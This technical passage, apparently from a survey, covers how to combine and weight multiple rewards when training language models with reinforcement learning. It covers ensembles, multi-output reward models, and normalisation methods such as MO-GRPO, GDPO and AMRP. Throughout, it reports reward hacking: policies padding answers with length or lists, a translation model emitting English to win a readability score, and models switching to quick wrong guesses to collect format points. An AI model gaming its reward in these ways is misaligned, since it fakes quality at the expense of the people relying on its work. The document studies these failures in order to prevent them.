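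Those flipped labels were random, whereas people's mistakes are often biased in the same direction. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. At each of three sizes, they pre-trained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one into five reward models per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pre-training runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

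Ensembles of reward models worked better when each model came from a different pre-training run. For summaries of Reddit posts, responses selected by an average of five separately pre-trained models beat the starting policy's 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for five models with the same pre-training and 85.3% for a single model. The model that judged these comparisons was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. Evaluation with a separate model, PaLM 2, showed more reward hacking in the policies trained with reinforcement learning.

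Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between ways of combining the scores, though taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry training leaves arbitrary for each prompt. One model might score every response to a prompt ten points below the others, and its score would then always be the minimum for that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

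Some errors persisted in every ensemble. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, but after training, roughly 50% of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. A penalty on disagreement can't catch an error that every member of an ensemble makes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members disagree usefully about text near the training data but extrapolate in the same wrong way when the policy moves far from it.

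Ensembles also take a lot of computation, because every member must score every response. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoided this by averaging the parameters of several reward models into one model. The models have to start from the same pre-trained model, since averaging networks trained separately from scratch doesn't generally give a working network. On a summarisation task, a policy trained with the averaged model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, according to an automated judge. The policy's quality still fell eventually, but averaging more models delayed the decline.

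Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging parameters keeps what the training runs have in common and discards mislabelled examples that each run has memorised in its own way. By the same reasoning, averaging would keep a bias towards length that all the runs had learned. Averaging also depends on shared pre-training, which made Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles less diverse.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves what the experiments suggested. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average reward approaches the policy that the members' shared mean reward would produce. If the members' errors cancel out, this is the policy the true reward would produce. If they share a bias, the policy inherits it, however many members there are. Much other recent work tries to change what a reward model learns instead of training more copies of it.

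### How many dimensions a set of rewards covers

Suppose a developer has three rewards, where A and B correlate at 0.9 and C is independent of both. The correlation matrix is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Its eigenvalues are 1.9, 1.0 and 0.1. They give the variance along three uncorrelated directions, with each reward scaled to a variance of 1. The largest belongs to what A and B have in common, the middle one to C, and the smallest to the difference between A and B. The participation ratio turns them into an effective number of dimensions:

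(sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues) = 9 / 4.62 ≈ 1.95

The ratio would be 3 for three independent rewards and 1 for three identical ones. It also equals K²/(K + 2S), where K is the number of rewards and S is the sum of the squared correlations over all pairs, so it can be calculated without the eigenvalues. Here S is 0.81.

Overlap between reward signals changes how much each one influences their sum. If the developer adds A, B and C with equal weights, the total has a variance of 4.8, of which A and B contribute 3.8. The total correlates at 0.87 with A but only 0.46 with C. The developer may have meant to give C a third of the influence, but most of the optimisation pressure goes towards whatever A and B share.

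The participation ratio does not measure the quality of the rewards. Adding random numbers as a fourth reward would raise it from 1.95 to 2.85. It also does not depend on the sign of a correlation. If A and B correlated at −0.9, the ratio would still be 1.95, although raising one reward would then usually mean lowering the other.

Correlations between rewards can also be misleading when they pool responses to different prompts. Suppose two responses to an easy prompt score (4, 3) and (3, 4) on two rewards, and two responses to a hard prompt score (1, 0) and (0, 1). Across all four responses the rewards correlate at 0.8, because both are higher on the easy prompt. Within each prompt the correlation is −1. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so the developer should subtract each prompt's average score for each reward before calculating correlations.

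### Reward models with several outputs

One reward model can produce several scores, and it is usually trained on separate ratings of each quality. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each of 21,362 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. They then trained language models to output a predicted rating for each attribute. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness and a measure of agreement between annotators, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

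| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.943 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.181 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.060 | 0.548 |

Helpfulness and correctness together make up only 1.06 effective dimensions, so a developer who adds both is mostly counting the same thing twice. Some of that overlap may be shared error, because the same people gave both ratings, and someone who missed a factual mistake would probably rate the response too highly on both. Coherence is a weak signal because its average rating was 3.64 out of 4, which leaves little room to tell good responses from bad ones. Low agreement between raters also tends to weaken correlations, so complexity may be more closely related to helpfulness than the correlation of 0.181 suggests.

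The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.256 in the earlier HelpSteer dataset to 0.060 in the new one, whose responses are three times as long on average. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a model trained on the new data is less likely to learn to treat length as a sign of quality. They also argue that giving verbosity its own output helps the model separate it from the other attributes.

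Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs trained on eight datasets, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. To combine the outputs, a small extra network called the gate produces 19 weights that are never negative and add up to one. The gate can put more weight on safety for a dangerous request and more on helpfulness for a maths problem. Its only input is the prompt, so the policy can't change the weights by changing its answer.

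Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, and no set of non-negative weights could cancel a bias that nearly all of them shared. Before applying the weights, ArmoRM therefore replaces each score r with

r − λ × (verbosity score)

and sets λ separately for each score so that the result no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset. If both scores have a variance of 1 and the measure is ordinary correlation, λ is simply the correlation between them. (The paper uses rank correlation.) With a correlation of 0.4, a response two standard deviations more verbose than average loses 0.8 points.

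This correction may remove too much, since longer answers are sometimes better. It may also stop working during training, because the policy's responses can come to differ from the reference data. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a set of comparisons in which the better answer is known, while the ordinary reward model it was built from scored 83.6. These scores measure accuracy before any policy has trained on the reward model.

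### Length as a shared bias

ArmoRM corrects for length bias after training, but a developer can also remove it during training. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and trains their sum to predict people's preferences. Extra terms in the loss push the length output to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality output not to correlate with it. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on the quality output.

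In the test data, people preferred the longer response 66% of the time. The correlation between reward and length was 0.45 for an ordinary reward model and −0.03 for the quality output, whose accuracy was only slightly lower, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%.

However, the paper's other accuracy figures show that much of the bias remained. When people preferred the longer response, the quality output scored it higher 82.4% of the time. When they preferred the shorter one, the output scored it higher only 45.4% of the time, though this was better than the ordinary model's 39.3%. These figures imply that the output scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, which is still more often than people preferred it. This is probably because the training loss measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, so a score can be unrelated to length across prompts and still favour the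 longer of two answers to the same prompt.

GPT-4 rated responses from ODIN's policies higher than responses of the same average length from policies trained with an ordinary reward model, even when that training included length penalties and limits on the reward. In a small study, eight college students also preferred ODIN's policies to those trained with a length penalty.

A separate output for length deals only with a bias the developer already knows about. In slides from 2025, Google DeepMind researchers describe using data augmentation to train a reward model that ignores features unrelated to the prompt, including features nobody has listed in advance.

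### Learning preferences and attributes together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested ODIN on prompts from a different source than its training data. The gold score rose slightly when they selected the best of several responses but fell when they trained a policy with reinforcement learning, so correcting for length was not enough to prevent reward hacking.

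The SMORM method uses one language model with two sets of outputs. One output learns from pairwise preferences, and the others learn to predict the five HelpSteer2 ratings. Preference data are plentiful and detailed ratings are scarce, so each kind of training is meant to make up for a weakness in the other. In tests with reward models and policies of 2 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising both in reinforcement learning and when choosing among up to 405 responses.

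The team also trained a preference model and an attribute model separately and averaged their scores. This worked better than ODIN in reinforcement learning, but in best-of-n selection it did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model was weak. Adding a poor measure of something that matters can therefore make a good reward worse.

With joint training, the preference output alone worked about as well as an average that included the attributes. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from what the shared model learns rather than from averaging in more scores. Joint training also made the reward models more accurate. With 40,000 preference pairs, the preference output averaged 71.0% on RewardBench, against 64.2% for an ordinary reward model and 65.2% for an ensemble of three. In a 7-billion-parameter model, joint training raised the accuracy of the attribute outputs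 from 66.0% to 79.9%.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, when preferences and attribute ratings are positively related, the average attribute score is at least c × (preference score) − ε. This bound offers limited protection, because ε can be large and the average can rise while one attribute falls. Their larger experiment, which used a 7-billion-parameter reward model and unfamiliar prompts, is a less clear test of hacking because even the ordinary reward model showed no obvious overoptimisation. SMORM's advantage there was a higher gold score.

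### Giving less weight to unreliable rules

Safety training often uses a list of rules, such as avoiding discrimination or protecting privacy, with a separate score for each. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, found an easy way to guess which rules are reliable. They had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules and measured the entropy of each rule's ratings. Entropy is low when most responses receive the same rating and high when ratings are spread evenly over the scale. The higher a rule's entropy, the less accurately its ratings predicted which response people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined.

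ENCORE weights each rule in proportion to exp(−H/τ), where H is the entropy of its ratings and τ is 2. Suppose there are only two rules. One gives 90% of responses the same rating and the other 10% a second rating, while the other rule spreads its ratings evenly over five grades. Their entropies are 0.33 and 1.61 nats, so their weights are 0.66 and 0.34. The second rule keeps about a third of the total weight even though its entropy is the maximum possible for five grades.

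These weights gave 88.5% accuracy on RewardBench's safety tasks, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a trained gate. Most of the improvement over equal weights came from one task about requests that a model should refuse, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

But entropy doesn't measure reliability directly. Suppose half of all responses are safe. A perfect rule that gives safe responses a 1 and unsafe ones a 0 has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and so does a coin toss. The paper's theorem avoids this problem by defining a maximally entropic rule as one that doesn't rate better responses higher than worse ones. That definition assumes the link between entropy and reliability that the theorem is meant to explain. The correlations are strong, but they come from ten rules on two safety datasets, so a developer with other rewards should check whether the pattern holds. If human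 preferences are available for that check, the developer can also use them to measure each rule's accuracy directly.

Entropy also doesn't measure overlap, so two near-copies of a reliable rule would both get a high weight. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) transforms the rewards to remove their correlation before adding them, which can reverse the sign of a weight. If two rewards correlate at 0.9 and the developer intends weights of 2 and 1, a standard form of this transformation produces effective weights of about 2.67 and −0.49. Among responses with the same first reward, training then favours those with a lower second reward.

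In the paper's experiments, the negative weight fell on length or structure, but the intended weighted total still rose higher than with a method that rescales each reward separately. With four rewards, most of the gain came from a higher share of responses that the program could read and that scored above zero (87.1% against 83.3%). The paper concludes that applying the intended weights doesn't explain the improvement.

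### Checks to run before training

A developer can look for signs of most of these problems before training a policy. They can start by sampling several responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the starting model, scoring every response with every reward, and recording simple properties such as token count and whether the response contains a list. If a reward rarely differs between responses to the same prompt, GRPO will learn little from it. Correlations within prompts show which rewards overlap and which rise with length.

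A reward model's accuracy matters most on the categories of prompts where it is least accurate. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine versions of the same 8-billion-parameter language model, and collected 12,190 votes from people who compared the results. Of the measures they calculated from human preferences, a reward model's accuracy best predicted how well people liked the policy. Accuracy on the worst categories of prompts was a better predictor than average accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.80. Nine models are too few to estimate that correlation precisely, but the result makes sense because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category.

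Each reward should also beat a rule that always picks the longer response. On the hard prompts in that study, this rule matched people's choices 59.8% of the time, compared with 60.6% for ArmoRM and 59.3% for a 340-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer2. On tasks with checkable answers, the length rule was right only 46% of the time and both reward models were right 61% of the time, so their scores reflected more than length. Neither was clearly useful as a training signal. People rated the policy trained with ArmoRM 11 points above the original model and the one trained with the larger reward model 6 points below it, and both differences were within the margin of error.

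To look for shared errors, the developer needs a reference judge, preferably people or a model from another family, to score a few hundred of the sampled responses. The most useful responses to examine are those that every reward scores highly and the judge scores poorly. They show what the rewards all favour besides quality, and adding another reward with the same fault won't help.

As a last check, the developer can apply mild optimisation by picking the best of 64 responses according to one reward, then measure changes in the other rewards, the judge's score and the simple properties. If the share of answers with lists jumps from 8% to 20%, reinforcement learning will probably push it further. Correlations measured on the starting model's responses may also change among the selected ones, so they are worth recalculating. Some faults appear only under stronger optimisation, and a short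 training run on each reward alone can reveal them.

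## Putting the rewards on a common scale

The simplest way to combine several rewards is to add them. The reward whose scores vary most between responses to the same prompt then has the most influence on training, whether or not it is the most important. A reward's average score has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the mean for each group of responses to the same prompt.

Suppose the policy writes three translations of a sentence, and two rewards score their accuracy and readability:

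| Translation | Accuracy | Readability | Advantage from the plain sum | Sum of separately normalised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.65 | +0.59 | +1.41 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.80 | +0.82 | +0.52 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.50 | −1.41 | −1.93 |

A is the most accurate and B is the most readable. The readability scores have a standard deviation of 0.12 and the accuracy scores only 0.06, so B ranks first by plain sum. The last column is the sum of the two scores after converting each to standard deviations from the group's mean. A ranks first in that column because its lead in accuracy is large relative to the spread of the group's accuracy scores.

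### Measuring each reward's influence

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. Their first theorem says that, in a large group,

correlation of reward i with the advantage = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ × σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are independent, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is σᵢ/σ.

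If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √26, or 5.10. Their correlations with the total are therefore 1/5.10 = 0.20 and 5/5.10 = 0.98. The squares of these correlations are each reward's share of the variation in the advantage, 4% and 96%. Dr. GRPO has the same imbalance, because the division by the standard deviation that it leaves out would scale both rewards by the same factor.

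The method that Ichihara and colleagues propose, also called MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding:

advantage = sum over all rewards of (score − group mean of that reward) / (group standard deviation of that reward)

Each reward in the example then has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the advantage. Multiplying a reward by ten or adding a constant to it no longer has any effect.

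### The translation experiment

Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. They used two rewards: BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and a formula for the readability of Japanese text. Both scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, but the readability scores varied more. On the test set, the standard deviation of a Llama model's scores was 0.16 to 0.23 for readability, depending on the type of text, and 0.05 to 0.09 for accuracy.

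Training the Llama model with GRPO on the plain sum of the rewards raised its readability from 0.67 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one sample, the model wrote a simplified English sentence instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. With MO-GRPO, readability rose only to 0.69, and accuracy rose to 0.66. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the trained models' translations with those of the starting model. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won.

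| Starting model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |

MO-GRPO won most often with every model, but its win rates are hard to interpret. The Qwen model won 88.8% of its comparisons even though its readability rose by only 0.01 and its accuracy didn't change. The team didn't ask people to judge the translations.

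The readability formula was also faulty, since it rewarded text in the wrong language. The same thing happened in translation into Chinese, where 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO. When the team added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, GRPO's win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0% with the same penalty. So most of the damage came from a flaw that the developer could have fixed in the reward, though normalisation limited the damage without anyone needing to find the flaw.

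The team also tested a scale that stayed fixed throughout training. They estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, instead of computing them from each group. Neither this version nor MO-GRPO showed reward hacking, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. However, the spread of a reward differs between kinds of text, so a fixed scale that suits news articles may not suit speech.

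Normalising each reward separately may achieve little when the rewards conflict. Ichihara and colleagues also trained models on two rewards, one from a reward model that tends to prefer long answers and one for matching the length of a reference answer. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, as one would expect if the normalised rewards largely cancel out. The sum of two normalised rewards has a standard deviation of 0.45 if they correlate at −0.9, compared with 1.41 if they are independent. They consider staying close to the starting model the best outcome in such a case, but a developer could get the same result without training.

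### GDPO, step by step

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different problem, which is that GRPO can produce no stronger an update when a response satisfies two criteria than when it satisfies one. Suppose the policy writes two responses to a prompt, and each response can earn one point for correctness and one for format. In one group the responses total 0 and 1, and in another they total 0 and 2. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71, because it divides by the standard deviation of the totals, which is twice as large in the second group. (The paper calculates the standard deviation with n − 1, so these advantages are smaller than the formula used earlier would give.)

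GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation) normalises each reward within the group, as MO-GRPO does. In the group with totals of 0 and 1, only one reward differs between the responses, so it contributes −0.71 and +0.71 and the other contributes nothing. In the group with totals of 0 and 2, both rewards contribute −0.71 and +0.71, so the advantages are −1.41 and +1.41.

Unlike MO-GRPO, GDPO then takes the summed advantages from every prompt in the training batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the batch consists of just these two groups, the standard deviation is 1.29, and the advantages become ∓0.55 and ∓1.10. The second group still counts twice as much as the first. Without this step, the advantages would grow with the number of rewards, by a factor of √K for K independent ones. Some training runs failed to converge when Liu and colleagues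 left the step out.

Separate normalisation does not break every tie. In the earlier group of four, with one response for each combination of right or wrong and short or long, the summed advantages are +2 for the short right answer, −2 for the long wrong one and 0 for both the long right answer and the short wrong one. A tie also remains in one of the paper's own examples, which has three responses that each total 1, where the first two earn one reward and the third earns the other. According to the paper, GDPO should give them non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

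### How well GDPO works

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. One was tool calling, in which a model chooses software functions and fills in their arguments. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. Averaged over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO had 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% of its outputs had the right format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its outputs had the right format.

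In mathematics, models were rewarded for answering correctly and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8% on AIME, a hard competition, and exceeded the limit in 91.5% of its answers. GDPO reduced that share to 6.5% with almost no loss of accuracy (29.4%), while GRPO reduced it to 10.8% but lowered accuracy to 23.1%. With larger models, GRPO was slightly more accurate than GDPO on several tests, and both methods lowered accuracy on AIME.

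In programming, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points over GRPO on four benchmarks when training used rewards for passing tests and for length. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about the same for both methods, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and fewer of its responses were too long. (The length reward in these runs counted only for programs that passed every test.)

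Other teams have found smaller or less consistent benefits from GDPO. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained programming models of four sizes on seven rewards. Average accuracy with GDPO ranged from 0.2 points lower to 1.6 points higher than with GRPO. In the tool-calling experiments of *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO on new prompts with three rewards (0.446 against 0.397), but slightly less accurate with two and with four. The training logs in *What Broke & Why* (2026) cover four GDPO variants, none of which beat a single reward that counted secondary qualities only when the answer was correct. One variant was unstable and another ran out of memory, so these results are weak evidence about the method itself.

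GDPO has also worked on images. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that an image generator trained with GDPO improved by 10.5% on faithfulness to the prompt and by 3.5% on PickScore, a model of people's preferences between images. Training on either reward alone made the other score worse. The paper does not compare GDPO with a tuned weighted sum, so its results don't isolate the benefit of normalisation.

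Hu and colleagues' own method did better than GRPO and GDPO. For the largest model, its average accuracy was 51.5%, against 47.3% for GRPO and 48.9% for GDPO. It divides the plain sum by a number that depends on the correlations between the rewards but not on their spreads. This changes how much one prompt's group counts relative to another's but not the ranking of responses within a group, so a reward with a large spread still dominates within the group. In the paper's illustration, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the total's variance. By the formula above, that reward correlates at 0.98 with the advantage and the others at 0.31 each, with or without the new divisor. The method's gains therefore can't be explained by a better balance between rewards within each group.

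### Small differences and outliers

Dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges small differences as well as shrinking large ones. If a reward's standard deviation is 0.5 on one prompt and 0.02 on another, the same difference in reward counts 25 times as much on the second prompt. In the tool-calling experiments of *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, the length reward varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among responses that passed the accuracy check. When all four responses in a group passed, the format reward was constant and had no effect, but GDPO rescaled the small differences in length reward to a standard deviation of 1. The paper suggests this as one possible reason why GDPO earned less training reward than its own method, but does not test it.

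The problem is worse when a learned reward model supplies noisy scores. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 on every prompt, and the responses' true quality has a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 0.1 on another. True quality makes up 92% of the variance in scores on the first prompt but only 10% on the second. Dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores gives both prompts the same influence on the update. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested leaving out this division with a single Bradley-Terry reward and found that both the quality and the variety of the policy's responses improved. The division made little difference when rewards were sparse and had no noise.

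Plain GRPO has the same weakness whenever only one reward varies within a group. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that received a small extra reward at each step for prediction. Varying that reward's coefficient tenfold had no consistent effect on the largest advantages, which stayed between about 7 and 9, and training collapsed at every setting. When the extra reward accounts for nearly all the variation in a group, dividing by the standard deviation cancels its coefficient.

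An outlier causes the opposite problem: it enlarges the standard deviation, which hides the differences between the other scores. If five responses score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, their normalised scores are −0.54, −0.51, −0.49, −0.46 and +2.00, and the first four are almost indistinguishable. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this calculation with one that sorts the scores, takes logarithms of the gaps between them and maps the result onto a normal distribution. An outlier then still ranks first, but by a smaller margin. On an instruction-following test, a small model scored 78.6% with GDPO and 81.7% with the new calculation.

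A developer with noisy rewards can avoid much of this by subtracting each group's mean but dividing by a standard deviation measured over the whole batch or on earlier data. Prompts whose responses are all about equally good then have little influence. The fixed-scale translation test is evidence that this can be enough to prevent one reward from dominating.

### Measuring the same quality twice

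Normalisation gives rewards equal influence only if they are uncorrelated. The second theorem of Ichihara and colleagues gives the correlation between each reward and the advantage after separate normalisation:

(1 + Zᵢ) / √(K + Y)

Zᵢ is the sum of reward i's correlations with the other rewards, K is the number of rewards, and Y is the sum of all the Zᵢ. In the earlier example of three rewards, where A and B correlate at 0.9 and C is independent, Y is 1.8. The formula gives 1.9/√4.8 = 0.87 each for A and B and 1/√4.8 = 0.46 for C. These values are the same as for the plain sum because the rewards already had equal spreads. Normalisation doesn't correct for overlap, so the quality that A and B both measure still counts nearly double.

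Adding more near-copies of a reward increases the imbalance. If five rewards all correlate with one another at 0.9 and a sixth is independent, each of the five correlates with the advantage at 0.94 and the independent one at 0.20. The independent reward then has as little influence as the reward with a standard deviation of 1 had when combined with one with a standard deviation of 5. A rubric in which five criteria cover accuracy in different words could have this effect even if every criterion has the same weight.

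The simplest remedy is to average rewards that are nearly copies of each other before adding them to the rest. If A and B each get a weight of one half, each has a correlation of 0.68 with the total, and C has a correlation of 0.72. The developer has to decide which rewards measure the same quality, but can easily find likely candidates by looking at the correlations within prompts.

Whitening makes this adjustment automatically, because it removes the correlations between rewards before adding them. Bai and colleagues used it to train LongCat-Flash, a large language model from the Chinese company Meituan, after testing it on a smaller model. In the smaller model, whitening alone raised the instruction-following score from 78.6% to 81.3%, and combining it with their new normalisation raised the score to 83.6%. But the combination lowered the creative writing score from 24.0% to 21.5%. For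 LongCat-Flash itself, they compared the full method only with GRPO, so its benefit over separate normalisation at that scale is unknown.

Whitening can also reverse the reward with the smaller weight, as in the earlier example with weights of 2 and 1. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* proves that, with two rewards weighted a and b, this happens when their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). It can't happen with equal weights, but with weights of 1 and 0.3 the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with those weights, the rewards for accuracy and format correlated at about 0.98 early in training. The average format reward then fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. The paper's full method also normalises over the whole batch instead of within each group. In the tool-calling runs with four rewards, it got a higher training reward than GDPO but was less accurate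 on new prompts (about 0.49 against 0.52). It is unclear from these runs whether whitening or batch-wide normalisation was responsible.

### What equal influence leaves unsolved

Giving every reward equal influence is a choice about priorities, and often the wrong one. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that it can be a problem when one reward is more reliable or more important than another, as safety is more important than style. Sometimes developers chose the original scales on purpose. If a factual error loses ten points and a formatting slip loses one, normalising each reward separately discards that ratio. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) avoids this in robotics by dividing all the rewards by the same factor, which preserves their proportions. Developers who normalise separately can restore their priorities by weighting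 the normalised scores. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adjusts such weights during training.

Normalisation also doesn't correct for one reward being easier to earn. Suppose a policy answers half of the time with a short guess, which is always wrong, and otherwise works through the problem at length and is right half of the time. A group of eight responses then looks like this:

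| Response | Number | Normalised correctness | Normalised brevity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short guess, wrong | 4 | −0.58 | +1.00 | +0.42 |
| Long working, right | 2 | +1.73 | −1.00 | +0.73 |
| Long working, wrong | 2 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.58 |

A right answer scores higher than a guess, but working through the problem doesn't always produce a right answer. Working through it has an average advantage of −0.42, so training makes guessing more likely. When half of the responses are guesses, this would happen at any success rate below 100%.

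In the mathematics runs of Liu and colleagues, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness fell. Correctness later recovered, more so under GDPO. But when Li and colleagues trained a policy on correctness and brevity with MO-GRPO, it ended up giving bare guesses, as it did with the plain sum of the two rewards.

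## Setting the weights, and changing them during training

Once the rewards share a scale, the developer has to decide how much each one counts. Most developers pick a weight for each reward and keep it throughout training, even when the policy has mastered one quality and still lacks another.

### What a fixed sum hides

Suppose a maths answer can earn one point each for correctness, format and length. With equal weights, a correct answer that fails on format and length has the profile [1,0,0] and scores 1. A wrong answer that passes only on format, [0,1,0], also scores 1, and one that passes on both format and length, [0,1,1], scores 2. Unequal weights can break this tie but create another. With weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, [1,0,0] and [0,1,1] both score 1.5.

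These ties matter because format is much easier to learn than mathematics. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 maths problems, weighting these three rewards equally. Between training steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. By subtraction, format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883. This gain was about four times the loss in accuracy, so the summed reward would have fallen only if accuracy had been weighted more than four times as heavily as each of the other rewards.

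The responses also became much shorter, although any response of up to 2,800 tokens received the full length reward. This was probably because generation stopped at 3,000 tokens. A response that reached this limit got nothing for length, and nothing for format unless it had already closed its answer block, so a short guess was the safest way to get both points.

Recovering from this state is hard because few groups still contain a right answer to learn from. If every response has a 25.8% chance of being right, about 91% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers. That share falls to 53% when the chance is 9%, and to 8% when it is 1%. GRPO can't learn from groups with identical scores, but *COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes use of them by also comparing prompts with one another. With several rewards, a group of wrong answers still produces an update, but it teaches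 only format and length.

Normalising the rewards separately doesn't reliably prevent this. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) used GDPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on correctness and length. Nearly all of its answers then stayed within the length limit, but its average accuracy fell from 33.3% to 14.7%.

### Adaptive weights, step by step

Yuan and colleagues propose a method called Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which recalculates the weights during training from three signals:

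shortfall S = softplus(k_s × (mean of all the rewards' averages − this reward's average))

volatility V = 1 + λ × (standard deviation / average)

progress P = softplus(−k_p × recent change in the average)

weight = K × S × V × P / (sum of S × V × P over all K rewards)

Softplus(z) is log(1 + e^z), which is close to z when z is large and close to zero, but still positive, when z is far below zero. A reward therefore gains weight if it scores below the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving, and it never loses all its weight. In the maths experiments, k_s and k_p were 5 and λ was 1. The averages are moving averages, updated at each step to 90% of the old estimate plus 10% of the new batch's value, so one unusual batch doesn't change the weights much.

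Here is one update with invented but plausible numbers:

| Reward | Average | Standard deviation | Change | S | V | P | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.25 | 0.43 | −0.01 | 2.35 | 2.73 | 0.72 | 4.61 | 2.72 |
| Format | 0.95 | 0.22 | +0.02 | 0.25 | 1.23 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Length | 0.90 | 0.30 | +0.02 | 0.31 | 1.33 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

With equal weights, the wrong but tidy answer [0,1,1] scored 2 and the correct but untidy one [1,0,0] scored 1. With the changed weights, the wrong answer scores 0.28 and the correct one 2.72.

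Most of this change comes from the shortfall. The progress signal differs little between the rewards, because averages move slowly from one step to the next. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, with average p, the standard deviation divided by the average is √((1 − p)/p). This falls as p rises, so volatility mostly duplicates the shortfall.

### How well AMRP works

Yuan and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of maths problems. These are the mean scores for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, out of 100:

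| | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

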